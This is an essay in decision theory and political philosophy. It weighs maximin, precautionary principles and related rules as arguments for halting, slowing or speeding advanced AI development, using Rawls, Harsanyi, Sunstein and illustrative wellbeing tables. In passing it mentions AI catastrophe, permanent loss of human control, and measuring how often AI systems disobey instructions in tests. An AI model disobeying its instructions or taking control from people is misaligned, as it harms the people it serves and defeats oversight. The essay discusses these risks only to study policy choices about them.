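# Maximin, the Worst-Off Generation and Precaution in Decisions about Advanced AI

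## The choice about advanced AI and the rules that look to the worst case

Maximin is a rule for choosing when the results are uncertain. A person who follows it takes the option whose worst possible result is least bad, whatever the probabilities. The American philosopher John Rawls made the rule famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he used it to argue about fair institutions. A related rule in environmental law, the precautionary principle, calls for protection against serious harm before scientists are certain of the harm. Some people now apply both ideas to artificial intelligence. They argue that advanced AI could at worst kill everyone, that no result of holding back would be as bad, and that developers should therefore stop or at least slow down.

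"Advanced AI" means systems that match or outdo people at most intellectual work. An AI catastrophe is an event caused by such systems that kills most or all people or permanently removes human control over the future.

Governments and companies have roughly three options: build advanced AI fast, build it slowly with more safety work along the way, or halt. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described nearly the same choice in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast is "reckless", and that his company looks for a middle way.

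AI companies are already deciding whether to slow development. On 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, although Amodei still calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia and profits from the construction of AI infrastructure, rejects the call to slow down, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) find no scientific consensus on the probability, and report that most of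 the experts who warn of extinction consider the risk unclear and therefore impossible to dismiss, rather than likely. The older figures they cite include a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which over a third of the researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Druzin and colleagues also report that worried researchers at the time put the odds of human extinction at 10% or more. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the right choices can make the risks "very small". The difference between a 10% risk and a very small one is enough to reverse most practical conclusions, which is one reason people are attracted to a rule that needs no probabilities.

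### Choosing with and without probabilities

The usual alternative to maximin is expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates the difference with two options. The first yields 7 units of wellbeing in one scenario and 6 in another, while the second yields 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first option because its worst outcome is 6, compared with 5 for the second.

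Now suppose the chooser learns that the first scenario has a probability of 0.99. The option that maximin selects has an expected value of 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 6 = 6.99, while the option it rejects has an expected value of 0.99 × 15 + 0.01 × 5 = 14.90. Giving up almost 8 units on average to save one unit in a case with a probability of 0.01 looks absurd, unless that unit makes the difference between life and death. Hardly anyone defends maximin as a rule for every choice, and Rawls reserved it for special conditions, one of which is that the chooser lacks probabilities.

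Maximin also requires less information than expected value. It needs only a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best, while expected value needs probabilities and numbers that measure how much better one outcome is than another.

We may not have probabilities for the possible outcomes of advanced AI. Decision theorists speak of risk when the chooser knows the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each, as an insurer can with car accidents. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, the chooser knows the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Decision theorists reserve "ignorance" for cases in which the chooser cannot even list the possible outcomes.

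Where advanced AI falls among these is in dispute. There is no record of earlier advanced AI projects from which to count failures, so the insurer's method cannot be used. Researchers give probabilities when surveyed, but their estimates may not be a sound basis for action. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems. This does not supply the missing probability, but it means that a decision about AI is partly a decision about how large that probability will be. Maximin cannot take this into account, as the figures below show.

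### Three things "the worst" can mean

People who argue for restraint often appeal to "the worst case" and "the worst off" interchangeably, which conflates three different ideas.

Maximin ranks options by their worst possible outcomes. Someone using it to choose between a halt, a slow programme and a fast programme would compare the worst result that each could have.

The worst case can also mean the situation of the worst-off people alive. This is a question of distribution, about who has least under a given arrangement, and it arises even when everyone knows exactly how the arrangement will turn out. Rawls's difference principle addresses it by requiring that social and economic inequalities benefit the least advantaged members of society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, economic arrangements must make these people better off than they would be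 under any alternative economic system.

The last is the worst-off generation, the one whose members have the lowest wellbeing under a given policy. It might be the present generation or one not yet born. Rawls gave saving for later generations its own principle rather than simply extending the difference principle across generations.

Rawls later said that the maximin rule alone cannot justify the difference principle, even if *A Theory of Justice* might have left that impression, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*. The two are easy to confuse because of how Rawls argued for his principles. He imagined people choosing rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position they will occupy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, they know nothing about their own characteristics or their social and historical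 circumstances, but they do know general facts about psychology, economics and the natural sciences. A person behind the veil who fears ending up at the bottom has a reason to make the bottom as high as possible. That person's worst outcome is to receive the worst-off person's share, so maximin seems to lead directly to the difference principle.

With AI, the three ideas can lead to different policies. A woman with an incurable disease that advanced AI would help doctors cure within ten years is among the worst-off people alive, and a halt would leave her there. Yet a halt may also be the policy with the least bad worst outcome for humanity as a whole. Someone who says "we must protect the worst off, so we must avoid extinction no matter what" has switched from protecting the worst-off people to avoiding the worst outcome.

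The philosopher Catriona McKinnon explicitly uses Rawls's concern for the worst off to argue for precaution on climate change. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she starts from his commitments that justice means making the worst-off group as well off as possible and that it applies between generations as well as within them. She then compares paying for precautions that turn out to have been unnecessary with taking none and leaving later generations a planet on which survival is very difficult or impossible. She considers the second outcome so much more unjust that she would choose precaution without knowing how probable it is. This argument would need to be changed to apply to AI. People born into a ruined climate would form a worst-off generation, but if AI kills everyone, the people it harms are those alive at the time, and no later generation exists to be badly off.

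### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

There are many precautionary principles. The standard wording comes from the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, from a 1992 United Nations conference. Under Principle 15, states should take a precautionary approach as far as they are able. When the environment faces serious or irreversible damage, they may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off cost-effective steps to prevent it.

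Principle 15 is a weak version of the precautionary principle, weaker than its reputation suggests. It bars states from using scientific doubt as a reason for not acting, but a state that declines to act for another reason does not breach it. It also requires no particular measure and allows states to consider costs.

Strong versions go further and call for action. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a well-known one at the Wingspread Conference in 1998. They wrote that when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They also moved the burden of proof from the public to the proponent of the activity. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic, has described an even stronger version, under which regulators must step in whenever there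 is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

The Rio and Wingspread versions of the precautionary principle have different consequences for AI. Under the Rio wording, a developer could not refuse an affordable safety test on the ground that nobody has proved the danger, but it could go on building. Under the Wingspread wording, the developer would have to show that its system is safe enough, and until it did, the default may well be to wait. Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle already obliges states, under international law, to regulate AI against the risk of extinction. Their reasoning follows the Rio pattern, and a state can meet a duty to reduce a risk through slow development as well as through a halt. An argument for stopping altogether needs a stronger premise, and maximin is the obvious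 candidate.

### An illustrative table

The invented figures in the table below show the average lifetime wellbeing of each of three successive generations. Higher numbers are better, and generation 1 is the people alive now. Failure means an AI catastrophe in which everyone dies.

| Policy and result (illustrative) | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Lowest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
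| Halt | 50 | 55 | 60 | 50 |
| Slow, and it works | 52 | 80 | 95 | 52 |
| Slow, and it fails | 20 | does not exist | does not exist | 20 |
| Fast, and it works | 60 | 90 | 95 | 60 |
| Fast, and it fails | 20 | does not exist | does not exist | 20 |

Maximin ranks each policy by the lowest figure it could produce. That figure is 50 for a halt and 20 for both slow and fast development. Since 50 is the highest, the halt is the maximin choice. The empty cells do not change this result. Counting a generation that never exists as zero would lower the worst figure for slow and fast development to 0, and the halt would win by more.

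The philosopher Martin Peterson has formulated a version of precaution that reaches the same conclusion in a different way. It rules out any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below a fixed floor. If the floor is 30, the rule excludes both slow and fast development, leaving only the halt.

The success rows don't affect the result. Maximin would select the halt even if fast development gave generation 3 a wellbeing of 9,500. The likelihood of failure doesn't affect the result either, so slow and fast development tie at 20. This is awkward for anyone who wants to slow AI down without stopping it, because the point of going slowly is to make failure less likely.

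Expected value takes probabilities into account. Suppose, again for illustration, that fast development fails 30% of the time and slow development 5% of the time, and count only generation 1. Fast development is then worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48, slow development 0.95 × 52 + 0.05 × 20 = 50.4, and a halt 50. Slow development ranks first by a narrow margin, entirely because of the probabilities.

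The table also makes a halt look better than it should, because it gives the halt a single row, as if it were certain to hold and nothing else could go wrong. Amodei's worry about authoritarian powers suggests a second row, in which the cautious stop, somebody else carries on fast, and the result is still a 20. With that row added, the worst figure for a halt is the same as for the other options, so maximin no longer favours any of them.

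### Two objections

Critics of reasoning from the worst case object that it would forbid all risky progress. Almost any powerful technology could conceivably lead to disaster. A laboratory that works on vaccines might release a new virus, for example. If a bare possibility is enough, one could draw up a table like the one above for every such technology, with a 20 in the failure row and a safe 50 beside it, and the answer would always be to stop. Sunstein adds that doing without a technology also carries risks, so a strong precautionary principle prohibits both acting and not acting. Defenders reply that only credible and very serious threats should trigger the rule, but they may struggle to identify those threats without relying on the probabilities that the rule was meant to leave out.

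The other objection is that delay harms people alive now. In the table, generation 1 gets 50 from a halt and would get 60 from fast development that works, but these averages don't show who would lose most from a halt. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a long halt means that particular people die who would otherwise have lived, and a rule based only on the 50 doesn't count those deaths. The same people would also die if AI failed, so they have reasons both for and against a halt. On the table's figures, fast development is the better bet for them as long as its chance of failure is below one in four, but maximin selects the halt even if that chance is one in a million.

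## Philosophical argument: when choosing by the worst outcome is reasonable

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) writes that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". He lists three features, taken from the economist William Fellner, that a situation needs before the rule becomes plausible. Anyone who relies on Rawls to argue for a halt to advanced AI therefore has to show that the choice about AI has these features.

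### Rawls's three conditions

For maximin to be reasonable, the chooser must lack reliable probabilities. A person who follows maximin ignores how likely each outcome is, which makes sense only if they have good reason to distrust the probability estimates. The chooser must also care very little, if at all, about doing better than the minimum the cautious option guarantees. Finally, the other options must have possible outcomes that "one can hardly accept".

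Rawls illustrates the rule with a bet whose payoff depends on circumstances outside the chooser's control. The figures below are his, except for the last column, which shows each decision's average payoff if all three circumstances were equally likely.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$700 | $800 | $1,200 | $433 |
| 2 | −$800 | $700 | $1,400 | $433 |
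| 3 | −$500 | $600 | $800 | $300 |

Maximin selects decision 3, because the most it can lose is $500. Choosing it means giving up $133 on average. That is a poor trade for someone who can afford to lose $800 and would enjoy winning $1,400, but a reasonable one for someone who will lose his home if he loses more than $600, has no particular use for winnings above $600, and has no idea how likely each circumstance is.

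According to Rawls, the case for maximin is strongest when all the conditions are met to the highest degree. He thought the original position, his name for the imagined choice of principles behind the veil of ignorance, came close to this. The people there cannot estimate probabilities, because the veil hides what they would need to know. They can secure a satisfactory minimum by choosing Rawls's principles, which guarantee equal basic liberties. The alternatives could leave them with something intolerable. Rawls mentions the claim that utilitarianism might justify serious losses of liberty, perhaps even serfdom, if society as a whole gained enough.

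In later work, Rawls argued that maximin can be reasonable even when the chooser knows something about the probabilities, if the guaranteed minimum is reasonably satisfactory and the other options could have altogether intolerable outcomes. A few rough estimates of AI risk therefore do not rule out maximin, but the case for it then depends more on whether people could be content with the guaranteed minimum.

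The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why even Rawls could not use maximin to justify the difference principle. A rival system might protect basic liberties, provide some form of equal opportunity and guarantee an adequate social minimum, without giving the least advantaged any further priority. People could accept the worst position in such a system, so the condition about unacceptable outcomes is not met and maximin is no longer justified. Maximin would likewise not justify halting AI development if a slow programme could reliably rule out catastrophe. The choice between a halt and slow development would then depend on ordinary considerations, such as cost and fairness.

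### Gardiner's core precautionary principle

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a version of the precautionary principle. Sunstein (2024) reports Gardiner's opening example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. If you choose option A, you either receive $100 or get shot. If you choose option B, you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B, and so would almost anyone who knew nothing about the odds, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot.

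Gardiner's core precautionary principle calls for precautions when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threat is realistic. He needs the added requirement because people can imagine a disaster behind any option. For example, the $50 note in option B might carry a fatal infection. If that possibility counted, both options would have death as their worst outcome, and maximin would give no reason to prefer either. It is difficult to say how credible a threat must be, but a danger that many AI researchers take seriously is more credible than an infected banknote.

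Gardiner thought that climate change met the conditions. The climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities of the size and timing of the damage, and the damage could be catastrophic. As for gains, he argued that stabilising emissions would be expensive but manageable within the world economy, especially compared with what climate change might cost. This is a looser standard than Rawls's, because people can care a great deal about a cost even if it is manageable.

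He also thought that the principle worked well for genetically modified crops. The political theorist Jon Elster had earlier used maximin to argue about nuclear power. Sunstein remarks that both examples now look badly out of date, which should make people careful about applying maximin to AI. People can easily believe that a new technology meets Rawls's conditions when nobody has much experience of it.

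*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that the principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases of precaution. It argues that several precautionary practices from navigation match those intuitions better, and denies that anyone can rank such practices from weak to strong. If that is right, precaution about AI could fail Gardiner's test and still be reasonable, because people could have good reasons to be careful that have nothing to do with maximin.

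### Whether anyone has reliable probabilities for AI

*Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber 2022) gives runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe whose likelihood is often difficult or impossible to quantify because it would be unprecedented. Experts give figures anyway, but Elster pointed out that one could also get a political scientist to estimate the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and that nobody would act on the estimate. Averaging the estimates of a thousand political scientists would not make the result much more reliable.

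Sunstein raises the same doubt about AI. He asks whether the probability of horrific harm within the next fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and clearly thinks nobody has a basis for choosing. He also warns, following the economist John Maynard Keynes, against treating the past as a better guide than it is. Earlier innovations did not produce horrific harm, but that may be weak evidence about AI.

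Rawls later stipulated that beliefs about probability must rest on established facts or well-supported beliefs about the world. Surveys of AI researchers record what the researchers believe, but usually not what supports those beliefs.

But the AI question is easier to answer than a question about Norway's politics in a thousand years. Developers can study existing systems and measure how often they disobey instructions in tests. That failure rate is evidence that should raise or lower an estimate of the probability of extinction, although it is not itself that probability. Sunstein himself thinks that regulators are rarely completely ignorant of probabilities. More often they face what he calls bounded uncertainty, in which they can place a probability between, for example, 2% and 30%, but cannot say where in that range it lies.

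Bounded uncertainty seems the better description of AI as well. Estimates of the risk run from Amodei's "very small", if developers make the right choices, to the 10% or more that worried researchers have given. No single figure in that range deserves much trust, but the evidence doesn't require treating risks of 10% and 99% as equally open possibilities. AI therefore partly meets the condition about probabilities, and on Rawls's later account that may be enough if it firmly meets the other two.

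### Whether the outcomes are unacceptable

If there is any outcome that people can hardly accept, it is human extinction. Permanent loss of control is harder to judge because it could take very different forms. AI systems might run the world and leave people in misery, or they might keep people healthy and entertained. Someone who measures outcomes only by wellbeing could tolerate the second outcome. A follower of Rawls would not, because the people in the original position refuse to trade their basic liberties for material gain, and people who have permanently lost control of their future can no longer govern themselves.

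The condition also involves a comparison with the cautious option, for which Rawls describes a minimum that the chooser "can, in fact, be sure of". A halt provides the 50 in the illustrative table only if everyone observes it, and people living under a halt could still die in a nuclear war or a pandemic. Supporters of a halt can reply that these dangers exist whatever happens with AI, so a halt at least removes one way for humanity to die. This is sensible, but it appeals to the total probability of disaster, and maximin disregards probability. To use the rule at all, supporters have to restrict the comparison to disasters that AI causes and explain why the others don't count.

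With that restriction, AI meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes better than either of the others.

### Why the condition on gains is the hardest to meet

The best argument that people should care little about the gains starts from the fact that life is already good for many of them. Under a halt they keep their homes, families, medicine and existing software. In the table, the present generation averages 50 under a halt and 52 if slow development works. A person who is content at 50 might well refuse to risk death for two more points, or even for the ten that fast development could add. A halt also need not be permanent. If people learn how to build advanced AI safely in thirty years, humanity will have lost thirty years of benefits but can enjoy them from then on.

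This argument is strong for a healthy person in a rich country. It doesn't work for the woman with the incurable disease, who would die within those thirty years. A halt guarantees her an early death, which is not a satisfactory minimum. It is also hard to see why someone in extreme poverty should be indifferent to a technology that might end it. The size of the benefits is uncertain, but Rawls's condition concerns whether people care about them, and these people have good reason to.

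Sunstein finds it implausible that governments should care little about what they would lose by following maximin on climate change, because sharply higher energy prices would probably bring unemployment and poverty. He makes the same point about AI, writing that eliminating its worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

Gardiner's example shows that whether it is reasonable to choose by the worst outcome depends heavily on the possible gains. Suppose that option A offers a drug that will save your daughter's life instead of the $100. The worst outcome is still that somebody shoots you, but you would no longer choose B immediately. You would want to know how likely the shooting was, and if you could not find out, you might choose A anyway.

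Defenders of a halt could fall back on the looser standard that Gardiner used for climate change, and say that the gains from AI are small compared with the loss of everything. On the table's figures, successful fast development adds 10 to the present generation's wellbeing, while failure takes away 30. Whether it is worth risking 30 to gain 10 depends on the odds. It is a good bet if the chance of failure is 1% and a terrible one if the chance is 50%. The looser standard is easier to meet, but anyone who cares about the gain of 10 still has reason to ask for the probabilities that maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

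They might instead argue that extinction would take away every later generation as well as this one, and that some extra wellbeing for people alive now is negligible by comparison. But anyone who counts later generations in the possible loss also has to count them in the possible gain, which makes it larger too. In the table, slow development that works adds 2 points for generation 1, 25 for generation 2 and 35 for generation 3.

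This condition is hard for AI to meet for a more general reason. The argument for danger depends on the assumption that advanced AI will be extremely powerful, since a weak system could not wipe out humanity or take control of its future. A system that powerful could probably also do a great deal of medical and scientific research, so the assumption that makes the worst outcome credible also makes the gains important. Someone who accepts the danger but doubts the benefits needs a separate argument about what AI can do, for example that destroying things is easier than curing diseases.

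### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational because it lets even tiny risks determine a choice. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he asks the reader to imagine living in New York and receiving two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago that requires flying there the next day. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, while the worst outcome of staying is a dull job. Maximin therefore selects the dull job, however safe flying is and however much you want to go to Chicago. Harsanyi adds that a person who took the rule seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

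Harsanyi identifies maximin's underlying fault as a lack of continuity. Maximin would select the Chicago job if the chance of a crash were exactly zero, but the New York job if it were one in a billion. No reasonable person's decision should depend on a change that small. Harsanyi concedes that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but argues that it does so only where maximising expected value would lead to much the same choices.

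The Chicago example is a weak objection to Rawls's restricted rule. Airlines and regulators know how often planes crash, and the job matters a lot to the person who wants it, so two of the three conditions fail. Rawls later wrote that it would be irrational to use maximin for every choice under risk or uncertainty, and that he and Harsanyi had never disagreed about that.

Their real disagreement was over the difference principle, and Harsanyi offered other examples against it. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi says that the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, even though it would do the other patient far more good. Rawls answered that he had never meant the principle for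 small-scale decisions like this: "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle." Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". A national health service allocating doctors between the most curable and the most hopeless patients faces the same problem on the scale of hundreds of thousands of people.

Rawls's reply doesn't justify using maximin for the decision about AI, even though that decision is as large-scale as any, because he was defending a principle for distributing goods. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insists that this principle and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". The rule for choice is reasonable when the situation meets the three conditions, and a large-scale decision can fail to meet them as easily as a small one.

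Rawls had already described a numerical version of Harsanyi's difficulty. A risky option gives either 0 or *n*, and a cautious option gives either 1/*n* or 1. When *n* is 2, the cautious option gives at least a half, and preferring it may be sensible. When *n* is 1,000, the risky option gives 0 or 1,000 and the cautious one gives 0.001 or 1. Maximin still selects the cautious option, since 0.001 is more than 0. Rawls agreed that this becomes irrational once *n* is large enough. He replied partly that such choices cannot arise in a society that follows his other principles of justice, because those principles limit inequality. No such limit applies to the possible gains from AI. But the worst outcomes of a halt and of AI development differ by far more than a thousandth of a point, so the decision about AI is much less one-sided than this example.

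Harsanyi's objection is therefore decisive against anyone who would stop AI because of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, but not against someone who puts the chance at 10%, which is not a tiny risk. That person may not need maximin to justify a halt, because with a 10% chance of failure, slow development has an expected value of 48.8 for generation 1, which is less than the 50 from a halt.

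Harsanyi also argued against the idea that maximin lets people avoid probabilities. Suppose he offers you a choice of two free bets, one that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If you bet on a win, you act as though the chance of a win is at least one half, whether or not you have thought about it. Likewise, he says, someone who follows maximin acts as though the worst outcome is nearly certain. A milder version of this point applies to the table. A person who cares about expected wellbeing in generation 1 and still prefers a halt to slow development acts as though slow development has more than a one-in-sixteen chance of failure. It is fair to ask them whether they believe the chance is that high.

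### Sunstein's conditions and objections

Cass Sunstein has argued both against maximin and, within limits, for it. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, describes the rule as in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", because following it will probably leave people worse off. He nevertheless finds it attractive in four situations:

- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
- The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that removing them may be worthwhile even in terms of expected value.
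- The probabilities have "fat tails", which means that very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, so the choice is one of Knightian uncertainty.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports precaution when the worst case is likely, or bad enough to outweigh its low probability. A regulator who eliminates the worst case in these situations makes the same choice as one who follows maximin, but for a different reason. The same is often true of fat-tailed risks if the regulator knows the distribution. Maximin adds to cost-benefit analysis only when the probabilities are unknown. Even then, Sunstein is cautious about using it when eliminating a danger would be very costly or would sacrifice very large gains. Technology sometimes offers extraordinary benefits whose probability is low or unknown. Sunstein calls these "miracles"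 and sees them as the mirror image of worst-case scenarios.

Sunstein's later article returns to Knightian uncertainty and discusses AI throughout. He considers four objections to maximin and ranks them from weakest to strongest.

Sunstein thinks the weakest objection is that the rule is trivial. If people can remove an unknown risk of catastrophe for a dollar, they should obviously pay it, and they don't need a theory to know that. Where Rawls's conditions hold perfectly, maximin is correct and hardly anyone would disagree with it. Real disputes arise because removing the danger means giving up a lot, and then the condition on gains fails. Despite Sunstein's ranking, this objection describes the argument about AI rather well. If the benefits of advanced AI were trivial, few people would want to build it, and nobody would need maximin to argue for stopping.

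Economists such as Richard Musgrave also objected that people would choose maximin only if they were infinitely averse to risk, since anyone less fearful would give up a little of the guaranteed minimum for a chance of much larger gains. Sunstein thinks this is a mistake. Someone who refuses to accept a known risk of 0.0001% in exchange for great wealth may be absurdly fearful, but under Knightian uncertainty the person does not know that the risk is small. He admits that the objection regains some force under bounded uncertainty. If officials knew that the chance of a terrible outcome was between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin would still require them to eliminate it. With AI, the objection is weak if the top of the credible range is 30% and strong if it is 0.05%.

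A more radical objection is that uncertainty of this kind does not exist. The economist Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Harsanyi's election bet is a similar argument. Sunstein replies that an observer could calculate subjective probabilities from how his two Labradors decide whether to run from strangers and mysterious noises, but this wouldn't show that the dogs knew the odds. People choose under uncertainty all the time, and their choices don't show that they know the odds either. This seems right as an answer to Friedman but less complete as an answer to Harsanyi, who can say that a chooser who acts as if disaster were certain still owes others an explanation.

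Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that Knightian uncertainty is rare, and he largely accepts it. Regulators can usually find relevant frequencies or at least give a range, and then Gardiner's argument does not apply in its pure form. But Sunstein adds that exotic cases do occur and that we are living with some of them.

Sunstein proposes that regulators who lack probabilities ask two questions instead of applying a fixed rule: how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by following maximin. A small improvement in the worst case can justify maximin if it is a matter of life and death, but not if it is barely noticeable and the cautious option gives up a large gain. To answer these questions, regulators need a rough idea of how good or bad each outcome would be, but not of how likely it is.

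Applying these questions to the table gives some support for a halt. The worst case under a halt is 30 points better than the worst case under development, and the present generation gives up only 2 points by halting instead of developing AI slowly. The support weakens if AI's benefits are anything like a miracle, or if later generations count. Sunstein also points out that a society has limited money for safety. If it spends heavily to remove one potential catastrophe of unknown probability, it may have nothing left for less extreme hazards that are almost certain to happen.

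Yet Sunstein ends the article by concluding that when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, it is reasonable to take strong protective measures. He names AI as an example. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". He introduces these closing paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help" from decision theorists, so he is not entirely confident in the conclusion. He also does not say that the measures should include a halt. Compulsory testing, limits on what developers may release, and slower development would all qualify, and they would preserve more of the gains he worries about losing than a halt would.

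### Safety work and ranges of probability

Maximin gives no reason to choose any of those intermediate measures over reckless development, since slow and fast development tie at 20 in the illustrative table. If a laboratory spent two years on safety work and cut its chance of causing a catastrophe from 30% to 5%, that would not count as an improvement under maximin. A measure that made failure impossible would count, as would one that made it less terrible, such as shelters in which some people survived, but most safety work only makes failure less likely.

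The principle of insufficient reason, another traditional way to choose without probabilities, does even worse. It treats outcomes as equally likely when nothing is known about their likelihood. Fast development would then be worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 to generation 1, and slow development 0.5 × 52 + 0.5 × 20 = 36. The halt is still best at 50, but fast development now ranks above slow, because the calculation counts the benefits lost by going slowly but not the extra safety. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary, because ignorance of the odds is no reason to think they are even.

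The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a better rule in 1989. It suits people who cannot settle on one probability but can rule some probabilities out. They calculate the expected value of each option for every probability they find credible, and note the lowest result. Then they choose the option whose lowest result is highest. In symbols, if *C* is the set of credible probabilities, the value of an option is

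V = minimum over *p* in *C* of [(1 − *p*) × value of success + *p* × value of failure].

Since failure is always worse than success, each policy's expected value is lowest at its highest credible chance of failure, *p*. For generation 1 in the table, fast development is therefore worth 60 − 40*p* and slow development 52 − 32*p*, each with its own value of *p*. Suppose that *p* is 40% for fast development and 10% for slow development.

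| Policy | Highest credible chance of failure | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0% | 50 |
| Slow | 10% | 48.8 |
| Slow, with better safety evidence | 5% | 50.4 |
| Fast | 40% | 44 |

This rule selects the halt if the highest credible chance that slow development fails is 10%, and slow development if safety research shows that the chance is at most 5%. Unlike maximin, it counts such research as valuable, because each percentage point off the highest credible chance of failure adds 0.32 to the value of slow development.

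The rule also takes account of gains. If successful slow development gave generation 1 a wellbeing of 60 rather than 52, slow development would be worth 56 even with a 10% chance of failure, and would easily beat a halt. Maximin and expected value are the two extremes of this rule. Someone who finds every probability of failure from 0% to 100% credible values both slow and fast development at 20, as under maximin, while someone who finds only one probability credible uses ordinary expected value. Since the uncertainty about AI is probably bounded, a rule between the two suits it better than either extreme.

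The rule can also account for the chance that a halt fails. If there is up to a 5% chance that a rival builds AI anyway and causes a catastrophe, the halt is worth 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 20 = 48.5. Slow development with a maximum failure rate of 10% is worth slightly more, at 48.8. Under maximin, the mere possibility of such a rival would produce a three-way tie.

Somebody still has to decide where the credible range ends, and a very small change in that judgement can change the answer. With a secure halt at 50, slow development wins if its highest credible chance of failure is 6% and loses if it is 7%. Nobody can measure the risk from AI to within one percentage point. Only the top of the range matters, so evidence that the risk might be as low as 1% makes no difference unless it also rules out the higher estimates. In practice, people would argue about which pessimistic estimates remain credible.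 That would be hard to settle, but developers could contribute evidence, whereas under maximin only proof that catastrophe is impossible would count in their favour.

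## Philosophical argument: whether precaution forbids every risky technology

The argument for a halt assumes that halting is safe. Critics of precaution reply that no option is safe, so a rule strict enough to forbid advanced AI would also forbid every other option, including a halt.

### The charge of paralysis

Sunstein (2002) argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that strong precaution forbids inaction as well as action, because precautions can themselves do harm. Regulators who demand years of tests on new drugs protect patients from harmful ones, but other patients die waiting for drugs that would have helped them. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Even the expense of a precaution can lead to deaths, since poorer people tend to be less healthy.

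Sunstein's example of the last problem is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, arsenic at the old limit of 50 parts per billion could kill more than 100 people a year. A limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year, and some estimates suggest that regulation causes one death for every $7 million spent, or nearly 30 a year. Other estimates are as low as one death per $50 million, and Sunstein doesn't endorse any of them. But a rule against every action with a small risk of serious harm would forbid both limits.

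The philosopher Neil Manson had raised a similar objection in 1999. He argued that measures against a technology may themselves threaten people's future wellbeing, so anyone who accepts the precautionary principle has to apply it to those measures too, according to the summary in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023).

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, went further, offering two mathematical proofs that no version of the principle can meet certain reasonable requirements on rational choice when a decision may have fatal results. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, disputed this. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that Boyer-Kassem had not questioned the logic of the proof, and Boyer-Kassem still maintained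 that nobody had shown the principle to be incoherent. Even a valid proof settles little if its premises don't fit the situation, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall objects that Peterson assumes a complete list of outcomes, a full ranking of them and at least a rough idea of which are more likely. Precautionary principles exist mainly for cases where people lack some of these things, and AI is probably such a case.

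Sunstein's charge is harder to avoid. An engineered pandemic could kill everyone during a halt, leaving generation 1 at 20 in the illustrative table. All three policies then have the same worst figure, as they do when a rival might ignore the halt.

Whether precaution forbids every policy depends on the rule. Peterson's version with a floor of 30 excludes all three, while maximin permits all three because it treats them as equally good. A government that followed maximin could therefore choose a policy, but it would have no reason to prefer a halt.

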